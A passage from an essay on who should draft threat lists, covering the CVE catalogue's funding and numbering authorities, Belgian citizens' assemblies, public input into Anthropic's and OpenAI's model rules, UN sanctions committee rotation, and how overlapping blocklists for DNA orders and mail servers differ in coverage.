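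Stenberg's project became a numbering authority in early 2024, so it now assigns the numbers for flaws in curl. That should prevent another mistaken entry by a stranger, but it also lets the maker of a product decide, at least at first, whether the product has a flaw. The people who run the catalogue accept this conflict of interest because researchers can appeal when a company refuses to list a flaw. The people who keep a terrorist list couldn't reasonably let the accused write their own entries, but they could publish each reply next to the accusation.

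The catalogue also has a single funder. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract was about to end, and the government extended it for eleven months at the last minute. The next month the EU launched its own vulnerability database, which was already in development before the warning. The catalogue's hundreds of authors could not have kept it going without funding for the system that connects them.

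### Drafting by the public

Unlike officials and vendors, most people chosen by lot have no career or product that depends on a threat definition. Since 2019 the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council of 24 members who serve for 18 months. It chooses topics for larger assemblies of randomly selected residents. The regional parliament has to discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects one. The assemblies have dealt with subjects such as nursing care and housing, so there is no record of how they would handle a threat list.

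Plural and rotating drafting bodies would probably be more useful for setting the criterion than for deciding the entries. Whether a gene contributes to disease is a question for biologists, and whether a man financed an attack may depend on secret evidence. But deciding how many harmless orders a country should delay to stop one dangerous one means weighing the two errors against each other, and expertise in pathogens doesn't settle that.

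In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. About half of its content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more stress on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. A model trained on the public's version did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in nine categories.

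That model was a research project. It led to only a small change in the text Anthropic actually used, when the company added a principle on respecting disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. Anthropic's own staff wrote the much longer document that replaced that constitution in January 2026, and they took comments from outside experts.

In 2025, OpenAI compared its existing rules, the Model Spec, with the preferences of more than 1,000 people in various countries, who ranked possible answers to difficult prompts. Their preferences mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, the company drafted changes and adopted some as clarifications. It also published the data. Participants wanted looser rules on erotica for adults and on political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI did not adopt those changes. It said the first needed more work before it could be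 released properly and the second risked large-scale political targeting.

Its method improved on Anthropic's in one way that matters for lock-in. Participants tested a text already in force, so they could object to particular passages, and outsiders could see which suggestions the company had turned down. But in both cases the company chose the questions and the participants, and decided what to adopt. A slanted question can also push a thousand respondents in the same direction, which makes their answers less independent than they seem. The public would have more influence over later revisions with a regular survey of a new sample, an outside body choosing some of the questions, and a duty to respond like the Belgian parliament's.

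### Does rotation waste expertise?

Committee chairs learn a great deal about the conflicts they cover, partly by visiting the countries concerned, and they use that knowledge when the Council negotiates resolutions. Security Council Report thinks the 2026 deadlock interrupted this. Departing chairs pass on some of what they know in a public briefing to the Council, though this can't replace two years of reading files. They have given these briefings each December since 2002, according to Security Council Report's *Briefing by the Outgoing Chairs of the Security Council’s Subsidiary Bodies* (2025).

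Rotation was only partly to blame for the loss in 2026, though. Terms are staggered, so half the temporary members normally have at least a year's experience. The five members that joined in 2025 were still on the Council and could have kept their committees, but the practice of reopening every post each year and approving the whole set together prevented this.

A more serious worry is that rotation shifts knowledge, and with it power, to whoever stays. John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty American states and reported in 2006 that term limits had shifted influence toward governors and possibly toward legislative staff. On the Council, the permanent members keep the old files, including reports by the Ombudsperson that newer members may never have seen. Those newer members will tend to rely on a government that has the files, and that government may have proposed the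 name.

Rotating drafters need the full record of each entry, a small permanent staff that the designator doesn't control, and enough time to read. Three-year terms with a third of the members leaving each year would probably work better than replacing every member every year. The people who wrote an entry could come back to explain it but wouldn't vote on whether to keep it.

### Do rival lists leave gaps?

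That depends on who gets to choose the list. Suppose three DNA suppliers use separate lists, each of which independently catches 90% of dangerous orders, and a determined buyer can try all three suppliers. The buyer fails only if all three catch the order, so the order gets through 27% of the time. Separate lists are clearly worse in this case, because a single shared list that caught 90% would let the buyer succeed only 10% of the time.

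For a mail server the result is reversed, because the person being protected chooses the lists and can use all three at once. A dangerous message then gets through only 0.1% of the time, but there are more false matches. If each list wrongly blocks 10% of harmless senders, the three together block 27%. An operator who finds that too high can require two lists to agree, which catches 97% of the dangerous messages and blocks 2.8% of the harmless senders.

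A terrorist financier can sometimes choose the country with the weakest rules, as the DNA buyer chooses a supplier. Phillips notes that sanctions generally work better when more governments join in. But a group's absence from one list may matter less than expected. Lundgren and colleagues examined monthly deaths in civil wars from 1989 to 2020 and found that each additional listing of a rebel group was associated with about 1.2% fewer deaths, which wasn't statistically significant. A listing by the EU was associated with about 5% fewer. These are correlations, and the study measured battle deaths, so it doesn't show how well listings prevent bombings abroad or stop money from moving.

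A shared minimum list with optional additions would close the worst gaps and still leave room for disagreement. UN members already work roughly this way, since all must freeze the assets of people on the Al-Qaida list and each can ban others. For DNA suppliers, the shared list could cover sequences that nearly every biologist considers dangerous, and suppliers could differ over the doubtful ones. A dishonest buyer could then shop around only for the doubtful sequences, and a laboratory with a harmless gene might find a supplier that had looked at the evidence and removed the gene from its own list.
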